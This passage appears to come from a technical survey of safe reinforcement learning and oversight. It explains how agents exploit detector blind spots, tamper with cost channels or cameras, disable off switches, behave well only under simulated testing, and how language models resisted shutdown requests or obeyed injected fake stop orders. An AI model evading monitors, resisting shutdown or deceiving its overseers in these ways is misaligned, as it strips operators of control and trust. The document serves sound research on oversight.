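If an agent happens on a rewarding act that the detector misses, reinforcement learning makes that act more common, so the detector gets more cases wrong as training continues.

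*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) is an early example. A person watched an agent learn an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have led to a forbidden outcome. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking for the rest of training. The Blocker depended entirely on the examples it had learned from, unlike a shield that engineers derive from a formal model.

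The Blocker prevented every forbidden outcome in Pong and Space Invaders, where those outcomes were simple. In Pong, it even stopped an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the agent was not supposed to lose a life on the first level, but losing one at the right moment made it repeat part of that level, where it could earn more points than on the next. An early Blocker kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent found a screen position where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

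The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. With the retrained Blocker, the agent still died sometimes, but its average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The rate without oversight was 0.005.

Blocking nevertheless worked better than a penalty alone. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that nobody blocked after the initial period. In Pong and Road Runner, these agents never entirely stopped causing forbidden outcomes, even though the penalty was larger than anything they could earn in an episode. In Pong, this appears to have happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a forbidden action moved back and forth between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued, and an unblocked agent had to repeat the mistake to relearn that it was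 penalized.

Detectors are also harder to train for rare acts. The person overseeing Pong needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 showed an attempt at the forbidden outcome, so collecting 120 examples took around four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the outcome, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A detector for attacks on operators would have the same problem, since a drone that rarely attacks its operator provides few examples to train on.

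A detector's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems that it could cheat on, and penalised it whenever a detector reported cheating. They compared real detectors with simulated ones, which took the correct label and reversed it at random. Simulated detectors with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy matched or beat real detectors of similar or higher accuracy, both at suppressing cheating and at preserving honest performance. The real detectors made systematic errors, which the models learned to exploit.

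Random errors are less harmful because the agent cannot choose when they occur. Suppose a detector gives the wrong answer about the drone with probability $e$, whether the drone attacks or obeys. Attacking gains 3.5 points and raises the expected number of reported attacks by $1-2e$, so a penalty deters it if

$$\lambda > \frac{3.5}{1-2e}.$$

The penalty must exceed 4.4 at 90 per cent accuracy and 8.75 at 70 per cent. At 50 per cent the reports contain no information, so no penalty is large enough. Wong and colleagues make a similar calculation for their 90 per cent detector, with an expected reward of 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem.

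Now suppose the drone's detector catches every attack except those from the north, and one in ten of the attacks used to test it came from the north. It again catches 90 per cent of attacks in the test. But a drone that always attacks from the north is never penalised, so no penalty, however large, will deter it. The detection rate falls to zero even though the detector hasn't changed.

### Tampering with the cost channel

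A detector may be accurate until the agent interferes with it. Suppose the operator reports attacks, and the training program records a zero whenever no report arrives. The recorded cost is then

$$\tilde c = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the channel works,}\\ 0 & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

This is why a drone that kills the operator can appear to satisfy the constraint. It then keeps its full 9.5 points, whatever the value of the Lagrange multiplier.

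The constraint can even create a reason to tamper. A drone gains nothing by disabling a camera that records its attacks, unless those records affect its reward. Once each recorded attack carries a heavy penalty, the drone does better by obeying only while the camera works. Suppose that disabling the camera reduces the return from an attack from 9.5 to 9. That is still 3 more than the drone gets by obeying, and raising the penalty does not change this. The designer could also forbid disabling the camera, but the report of that violation would have to be sent before the camera stopped working.

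*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to analyse when an agent has an incentive to tamper. The agent has one if it can tamper and doing so raises the reward it observes. The paper distinguishes changing the program that computes the reward from changing the information the program receives. The same distinction applies to costs, so the drone might edit the software that counts attacks, or it might cover the camera.

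In their grid world, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward program mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on tiles that change what the program rewards. An agent that maximises observed reward will make the program reward both objects and then collect both.

One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward program, so that changing the program earns nothing by itself. But an agent that foresees how a changed program would alter its later actions still has a reason to protect the current one, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If the agent instead plans as if the current program will always be in force, it has no reason to change the program or prevent its correction, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

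For costs, the drone would apply its current cost function to the events it predicts rather than the reports it expects. A plan to kill the operator would then have a cost of 1 even if no report could follow. To handle false sensor readings, Everitt and colleagues suggest computing reward from the agent's overall belief about the world. A picture of a diamond taped over the camera would then not count as a diamond if the agent could tell it was only a picture.

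These remedies remove the incentive only if the reward program does not itself affect the world and interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. The agent also needs a model that predicts the effects of its actions. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, as usually implemented, learn from recorded costs without such a model, so a designer could not simply add these remedies to them.

Tampering can also stop agents from learning a task when the reward doesn't favour abandoning it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward for relieving three artificial needs, such as the need to see something new. In some runs, they could take an action that reset all the needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with that action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

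An episode that failed at the task could earn at most 0.75, and Metoyer found a successful route that earned more than that on every layout checked. The best policy would use the reset once or twice and still reach the goal. The agents instead kept choosing actions almost at random, so they had failed to learn rather than found an exploit. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, every run succeeded at the task again, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 did. The reset did not affect how the program counted or applied the penalty, so the result supports penalising tampering when the penalty goes through a channel the agent can't reach.

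### Asking about an action the agent does not take

If the agent can reach every channel, the designer can try to make tampering useless. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) replaces rewards with approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its later consequences. The agent seeks only the highest approval for its next action and does not add up future ratings.

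At each step, decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and training uses only that rating. Suppose the drone is equally likely to obey or to tamper, the supervisor rates obedience 1 and tampering 0, and carrying out tampering adds 5 to the next rating. In ordinary training, obedience receives 1 and tampering receives 5, so tampering becomes more common. With decoupled approval, the drone tampers half the time whichever action is being rated, so both average ratings rise by 2.5, to 3.5 for obedience and 2.5 for tampering. The difference between them is still 1, as it would be without tampering.

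The general proof has the same form. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ its true approval, and $c_{s'}$ the distortion in the state $s'$ that results from the action it carries out. The average update to a policy with parameters $\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]
=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

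The distortion drops out because it is independent of $k$, and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is always zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored each rating as the distance between two blocks that the agents could push or throw.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
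| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its tampering, at 6 per cent, was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that rate, but most of the improvement came from approval and short-sighted training, which reduced tampering from 78 to 18 per cent. Decoupling then reduced it to 6 per cent.

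The tampering detector is another case where a test before training was a poor guide to later performance. In the test, the detector caught every episode of tampering by a held-out ordinary agent. But an agent trained against it eventually tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount. The proof fails if an action raises only its own rating, as when a drone takes over the approval console and makes it approve attacks. A broken link that returns zero for every question does less harm. Steps taken while the link is broken add nothing to the average update, so learning slows down but keeps its direction, and it stops only if the link never recovers.

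Accurate approval is also a strong assumption. In the experiments, the ratings came from a network that had learned from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never carried out. A designer could collect costs the same way, by asking whether a proposed action would be a violation, but the answer would be a prediction rather than a count of actual violations.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed short-sighted training further and tested it on a task with an oversight camera. The agent should push one box into a hole, and the camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with another box and then getting both boxes into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but agents trained on one step at a time did not, because blocking it earned no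 immediate reward and the overseer's approval did not favour it.

Whether one-step training stops the drone from evading oversight depends on how the drone does it. Destroying the tower earns points only when later strikes succeed, and one-step training gives the shot at the tower no credit for them. But a strike that lands before a veto can arrive earns its point at once, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't solve single-step exploits. The method also depends on approval that reflects the overseer's own judgement. In a loan-approval task, they instead based the approval on what happened when a fixed model completed the task, and the agent learned to covertly pass on the applicant's nationality, which the task prohibited.

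### Counting missing data as a violation

A simpler precaution is to keep the agent from treating a missing signal as a good one. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a model in which every action has a reward, but the agent may see an "unobservable" mark instead. If a human supervisor gives the rewards and then leaves, the agent sees only the mark, although the task has not changed. In one example, the agent can take some gold bars or choose a path that leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but it can never learn which. The method assumes the worst about the path, so the agent takes the gold.

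The same pessimism can protect a constraint. Let the training program charge the highest possible cost for every step without a report. Provided that the reports that do arrive are correct, the recorded cost is never below the true cost, so

$$J_C(\pi) \le J_{\tilde C}(\pi) \le d$$

for any policy that meets the budget on paper. The charge must apply at every step. If an outage costs 1 in total and three violations would cost 3, the drone saves 2 by causing the outage first.

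The program that detects missing reports has to run where the drone cannot alter it. The rule also does nothing about forged reports, so a drone that sends a false "no violation" message at the expected time receives no penalty.

Accidental outages also make the budget harder to set. Suppose bad weather cuts the link on 5 per cent of missions and each outage counts as one attack. No drone that flies can then meet a budget of zero. With a budget of 0.1, the drone could cut the link deliberately on about 5 per cent of the remaining missions and still comply. A backup transmitter would make accidental outages rarer, which would let the designer set a lower budget.

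Keeping the channel open may also reduce the agent's reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can switch monitoring on or off with a button, and it loses reward while monitoring is on. The penalty for a silent channel would have to exceed the reward the agent keeps by avoiding that loss, plus whatever it could gain unobserved.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) points out that if no reward is ever observable, the agent can never know whether its policy is the best one. Pessimism about costs has a related weakness. It gives the drone a reason not to break the link, but if a storm breaks it, every step carries the maximum cost until contact returns, so the drone incurs the same cost whether it attacks or obeys.

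## Do trained agents learn to avoid being interrupted?

A cost budget works by changing what the agent learns. An operator can also override the agent directly by replacing its chosen action. If a veto locks the drone's weapon, the drone can't fire even when it chooses to, whatever it has learned so far. But training continues on the records of such missions, and the drone may learn from them that it scores more when the operator can't intervene. Whether it does depends on how the algorithm treats the steps at which the operator chose the action.

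### Q-learning and Sarsa

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside before it earns anything. The average reward for outdoor work is therefore 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though the designer cares more about the boxes outside. The off switch still works, so staying indoors is not circumvention, but the same loss of reward would give the robot a reason to disable the switch if it could.

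Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as an event in the world. The agent then acts according to

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid s) = \theta\, I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \big(1-\theta\, I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

$I(s)$ is the probability that an interruption is called in state $s$, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy the agent follows during one, and $\theta$ is the probability that a called interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, after learning under interruptions, its own policy $\pi$ eventually does as well as the best policy for a future without them. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

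Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has this property, and its close relative Sarsa does not. Both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the future return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, they move the table entry a little way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{executed}}).$$

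Q-learning assumes that the best available action comes next, while Sarsa uses the action that did come next, including any override.

Suppose the drone flies to a target and can then fire for 1 point, with no discounting, and the operator overrides half of its shots at random. Before flying, the drone can disable the radio, which prevents overrides but loses it 0.2 points. Both algorithms learn that firing is worth 1 and holding fire is worth 0, because the records list the action the drone carried out. Q-learning therefore values the flight at 1 with the radio on and 0.8 with it disabled, so it leaves the radio on. Sarsa averages over the values of the actions carried out next, so it values the flight at only 0.5 with the radio on. This is less than the 0.8 it gets with the radio disabled, so it disables the radio.

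Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible using a world with two states. In the first, the agent can earn 0.9 at every step. It can also earn 1 per step by moving to the second state, where an interruption sends it back with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts, but less than 1.75 if interruptions take effect at least half the time, so Sarsa learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it. Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change: it draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the agent executed.

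### Why the override must sometimes fail

These results require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, which it cannot do if somebody always blocks the same action. Suppose the operator now overrides every shot at a certain kind of target, and the table starts at zero. Q-learning never learns that firing with the radio on is worth 1, so its value for that flight stays at 0, but it does learn that firing with the radio off is worth 1. Disabling the radio is then worth 0.8 and becomes the best option in the table, so the perfectly reliable veto makes Q-learning favor circumventing the operator.

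Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by letting some interruptions fail. In one of their schedules, the probability that an interruption takes effect at step $t$ is

$$\theta_t = 1-\frac{c}{\log t},$$

with $c$ no greater than 1. If $c$ is 1, the stop button still fails about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but slows the exploration that the proof needs. A designer could accept such failures in a simulator, but hardly on a live range.

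They also proved a weaker form of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. Greater learning ability therefore does not in itself make an agent resist interruption.

### Modified actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to other kinds of override and other algorithms. Its modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) is an ordinary MDP plus a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP, this probability is just $\pi(a\mid s)$.

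An action constraint is a special case. If $C(s)$ is the set of permitted actions, then

$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in C(s)}\pi(b\mid s)} & \text{if } a\in C(s),\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, if a drone's policy is to fire with probability 0.6, turn with 0.3 and wait with 0.1, and the constraint forbids firing, the drone turns with probability 0.75 and waits with 0.25. This constraint blocks the act, whereas a CMDP budget limits a total cost. The function can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor tests the agent in a simulator before letting it act.

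An agent that ignores how people change its actions generally gets a lower return than it could, as *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on causal models of agency, points out. Langlois and Everitt identify two ways in which an agent might adapt:

- It can steer towards states where people modify its actions less, by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch. They call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive.
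- It can shape its policy so that it triggers less intervention, for instance by appearing easy to interpret when it is not. They call this an adversarial policy incentive.

The Road Runner agent took the first route when it found a screen position where the Blocker failed. A learning algorithm can create either incentive only if the policy it converges to depends on $P_A$. Langlois and Everitt worked out when this dependence arises for four objectives.

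| Objective | Algorithm | Next action it assumes | Seeks states with less oversight | Shapes its policy to avoid intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | None; it uses the total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The best one | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's policy | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The one carried out | Yes | No |

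Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and move towards those that earn more total reward. If an override lowers that total, the method favours changes that prevent the override. Q-learning's equation does not contain $P_A$, and its solution is the best policy for a world without overrides. Virtual Sarsa, which updates in the same way as Safe Sarsa, reaches the same solution as Q-learning.

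Empirical Sarsa, which is ordinary Sarsa, includes the effects of overrides in its estimates of later rewards, so it may disable a switch now to prevent an override later. But it chooses its present action as though that action will certainly take effect, so it has no incentive to disguise it. In some MAMDPs its equations have no solution, and Langlois and Everitt could prove convergence only when a solution exists.

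### An agent that behaved well only in simulation

In the Simulation-Oversight task, the agent first chooses whether to work in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a fault in the reward. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the fault earns 1 point more in each. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the fault there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

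Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each algorithm learned the same policy in every run. The average returns below follow from the rewards.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
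| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies passed every simulated test and then exploited the fault in the reward in reality. A supervisor who judged agents by how rarely they needed intervention would have ranked this one first. Q-learning kept attempting the exploit and losing points. Langlois and Everitt argue that its behaviour is preferable despite the low return, because it makes the fault obvious. A drone that was similarly indifferent to being overridden would keep trying to fire at targets the operator had vetoed many times. It would not attack the operator to stop the vetoes, but only a working override would prevent it from firing at those targets.

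The deceptive policy was also harder to find. Evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms to reach it.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small test with an off switch. An agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its route passes through a corridor tile where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable the interruption by pressing a button, but reaching the button requires a detour.

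The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same task. An agent that leaves the button alone therefore earns 42 points if it isn't interrupted and loses 100 if it is, for an average of −29. An agent that takes the detour to press the button always earns 38. Leike and colleagues score safety only on the episodes without an interruption, where the direct route earns 4 more points.

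Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned not to press the button, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press it. In some runs, Virtual Sarsa switched between the two strategies during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

A constraint would also work in this grid. The button is the only way to avoid the interruption, so if the agent had a budget of zero presses, the direct route would maximise its return. A fixed penalty would have to exceed 67 points, the difference between 38 and −29.

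Indifference protects the switch less well than such a constraint. A Q-learning agent places no value on keeping the interruption working, so it would press the button in passing if the button were on the shortest route. This would not count as circumvention, because the agent would gain nothing from disabling the interruption, but the operator would still lose the switch.

Indifference also makes an agent careless about damage to itself. In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent can drink whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky is worth 5 points and the gold 50, but after drinking, the agent acts at random most of the time, so it struggles to reach the gold. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller version, in which a random action replaced the drunk agent's choice 90 per cent of the time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, because they valued the rest of the journey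 as if their chosen actions would still be carried out. The two algorithms that had disabled the off switch avoided the whisky.

No algorithm handled both tasks correctly, but a designer can get the right behaviour from Q-learning by choosing what to record. Q-learning ignores a change to the agent's action if the records show the action carried out, but takes it into account if they show the action the agent chose, because the change then appears to be part of the environment. For the drone, the designer would record "hold fire" after a veto, but "turn left" when a damaged rudder takes the aircraft right. The designer must therefore know in advance which changes the drone should ignore. The method also works only when the change depends on the policy's choice in the current state, so it fails if a supervisor tests the policy in other states.

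The same distinction limits the guarantee for off switches. Leike and colleagues note that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the interruption overrides the agent's action. If a switch instead cuts the motors while the records still show "move forward", the agent would learn that moving forward fails in that place, and would learn to avoid the place or disable the switch.

### Do the algorithms in constrained training behave like this?

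The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair, and unlimited visits to each pair. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which produced many of the constrained results described earlier, are instead policy-gradient methods that use neural networks. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely when high returns followed them and less likely when low returns did.

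Such training can probably teach an agent to avoid interruptions, although neither set of proofs covers it. If a policy-gradient agent in the off-switch task sometimes presses the button by chance, training makes pressing more likely, because episodes with a press return 38 on average and those without return −29. Like evolution strategies and Empirical Sarsa, the method learns from the returns that occurred, including the effects of overrides. A Lagrange multiplier does not change this unless pressing the button has a constraint cost. If the designer counts every override as a violation, the agent gains even more from pressing the button, because it also avoids the cost of being overridden.

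One detail of Leike and colleagues' experiments supports the inference. They trained Rainbow, an improved form of Q-learning that normally adds up several actual rewards and then estimates the rest. When it added up three, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so they reduced the number to one to keep it from adapting. Whole-episode returns include many more actual rewards. An algorithm that can learn from them that whisky reduces later reward can presumably learn the same about an off switch.

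Policy-gradient methods may still be less prone to the deception that evolution strategies learned. In Simulation-Oversight, the agent's training records omit the supervisor's test run, so the agent can't learn from them that behaving well in simulation leads to freedom in reality. The records do include the point it earns for exploiting the simulation. By this reasoning, a policy-gradient agent would end up choosing the simulation and exploiting it, like Empirical Sarsa. A network that shares what it learns across situations might behave differently.

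The literature does not settle whether trained agents learn to avoid being interrupted. Leike and colleagues list policy gradient among the methods that are not safely interruptible and say that a simple change to the method sometimes helps. They cite Orseau and Armstrong, who had left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. The appendix to Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* contains one small test of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. The agent chose among options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment modified its choices to favour the options its policy made least likely. Evolution strategies learned to put most weight on the worst option and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best option and earned −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices between the best and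 the middle option and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the modification as Q-learning did nor adapted to it successfully. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

### Drones trained with overrides

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applied the MAMDP to simulated civilian drones, or unmanned aircraft systems (UAS). The drones were trained with PPO to reach a destination among up to ten moving aircraft. As training progressed, up to half of the episodes contained an override, in which a supervisor program steered the drone for between half a second and two seconds. Some supervisors steered towards safety, and one was designed to steer towards the nearest aircraft.

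Conrad and colleagues gave the drone's proposals during an override no credit or blame, since the drone had not chosen the actions taken. This resembles Safe Sarsa's use of the agent's own actions, but their algorithm still counts rewards from the override when evaluating the drone's earlier actions. Training could therefore still reward the drone for disabling the supervisor before an override, if it were able to. In these experiments it had no way to do so, and the overrides during training began at random times, so it could do little to prevent them.

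The study measured what happened after the supervisor returned control. A standard drone relied on a memory of recent observations, and an override disturbed that memory as well as the flight path. In 15 per cent of paired tests, the drone collided after the override but not in an otherwise identical flight without one. Three designs that signalled to the network when an override had occurred reduced that rate to 4 to 6 per cent, with no loss of performance on uninterrupted flights. Erasing the memory when control returned made collisions more common.

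One long override did more harm than several short ones. In about 30 per cent of tests with four half-second overrides, the standard drone failed a mission it would otherwise have completed. With one two-second override, it did so in 48 per cent. An operator who knows that a two-second override may cause a crash will hesitate to use it, so an oversight channel can lose much of its value even if the drone never interferes with it. Conrad and colleagues did not test whether the drones would avoid overrides if they could.

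### Language models asked to stop

Tests on language models usually give the order to stop as text, which the model must choose to obey, instead of overriding the model's actions. Q-learning's indifference to interruption would not help, because ignoring the text is an action like any other and may earn reward if it lets the model finish its task. The models in these tests were not trained under a formal constraint such as a CMDP budget, so the results show how current models behave without one.

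*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

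Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, concluded that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear and conflicted with the task. Clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in their experiments, though they do not claim that the same wording would work everywhere. Thorstad adds that the experiments covered a single task, that no harm depended on whether the models shut down, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the remaining resistance once the models had been told to comply. These are good reasons not to infer that models will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But an agent that misreads an order to stop is still a problem for its operator, who may not have time to reword the order in an emergency.

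In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of work. They inserted a shutdown request into recorded sessions of programming and other computer tasks, then logged the model's next response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the controlling program to check that the request carried the operator's digital signature. Combining the seven models with three collections of 50 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions for it gave 63,000 tests.

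The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions. In a separate run without signatures, most models failed much more often. In another test without signatures, the researchers hid fake shutdown orders in files and query results that the models read. The correct response was to carry on.

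| Model | Did not stop, signature available (Terminal-Bench 2) | Did not stop, no signature (Terminal-Bench 2) | Stopped for a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
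| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop requests had no signatures, the models that stopped most readily for the operator also tended to stop for anyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the real requests and most of the fake ones, while Qwen ignored every fake request and almost half of the real ones. A constraint on disobedience therefore needs a reliable way to tell who made a request, because rewarding a model for stopping at any request would give control to whoever could place text in front of it.

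Authentication did not prevent every failure, since about 61 per cent of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine. Some of these models prioritised the unfinished task, as an agent trained to complete tasks might. Others may have misunderstood the controls. In 18.5 per cent of the failures that Biyani and colleagues analysed from these sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

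The test begins when the shutdown request arrives, so it cannot detect an agent that prevents the request. A model that persuaded its operator never to make one would get a perfect score.

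## Can outside enforcement and a safe default remove the incentive?

In the shutdown tests on language models, the order was text that the model could follow or ignore. A shield is a component outside the agent that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state, so it does not depend on the agent's obedience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a shield for an agent that is still learning.

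### From a written rule to a blocked action

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

The designer first writes these requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". The tank must satisfy $G(\text{level}>0)$ and $G(\text{level}<100)$, and one of the two rules for the valve is

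$$G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow(XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big).$$

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for two more seconds. The method handles only safety conditions, meaning those whose violation always shows within a finite time. These include "the tank never overflows" but not "the tank is eventually full", because a tank that has been empty for a year may still fill.

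The designer then builds an abstraction, a coarse model of what the environment can do. In the tank's abstraction, each second between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The abstraction doesn't need probabilities, but it must allow everything that can really happen.

A program combines the rules and the abstraction into a game. At each turn, the environment chooses what the agent observes and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it ever reaches a forbidden state. The winning region $W$ contains the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the program starts with $W_0$, all the states that are not forbidden, and removes states in rounds:

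$$W_{k+1}=\{\,g\in W_k:\ \text{for every observation } l,\ \text{some action } a \text{ gives } \delta(g,l,a)\in W_k\,\}.$$

Here $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the state that follows $g$ after observation $l$ and action $a$. The program stops when a round removes nothing. The tank's game has 602 states, most of them winning.

The shield blocks every action that would take the system out of $W$. In the tank, it stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and at 2 litres per second, a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. The shield therefore acts several seconds before an overflow could happen, whereas a cost function that counts overflows stays at zero until one does.

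Designers can put the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the training program can penalise a rejected choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to keep running after training. A drone trained this way may have learned no restraint. The shield then becomes one more oversight channel, and the drone would gain by disabling it if it could.

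### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation of the condition and always leaves the agent at least one action, provided that the abstraction allows everything the environment can do and the agent starts in the winning region. This holds with certainty from the first step of training, however badly the agent learns. None of the constrained algorithms described earlier offers this guarantee.

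The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards.

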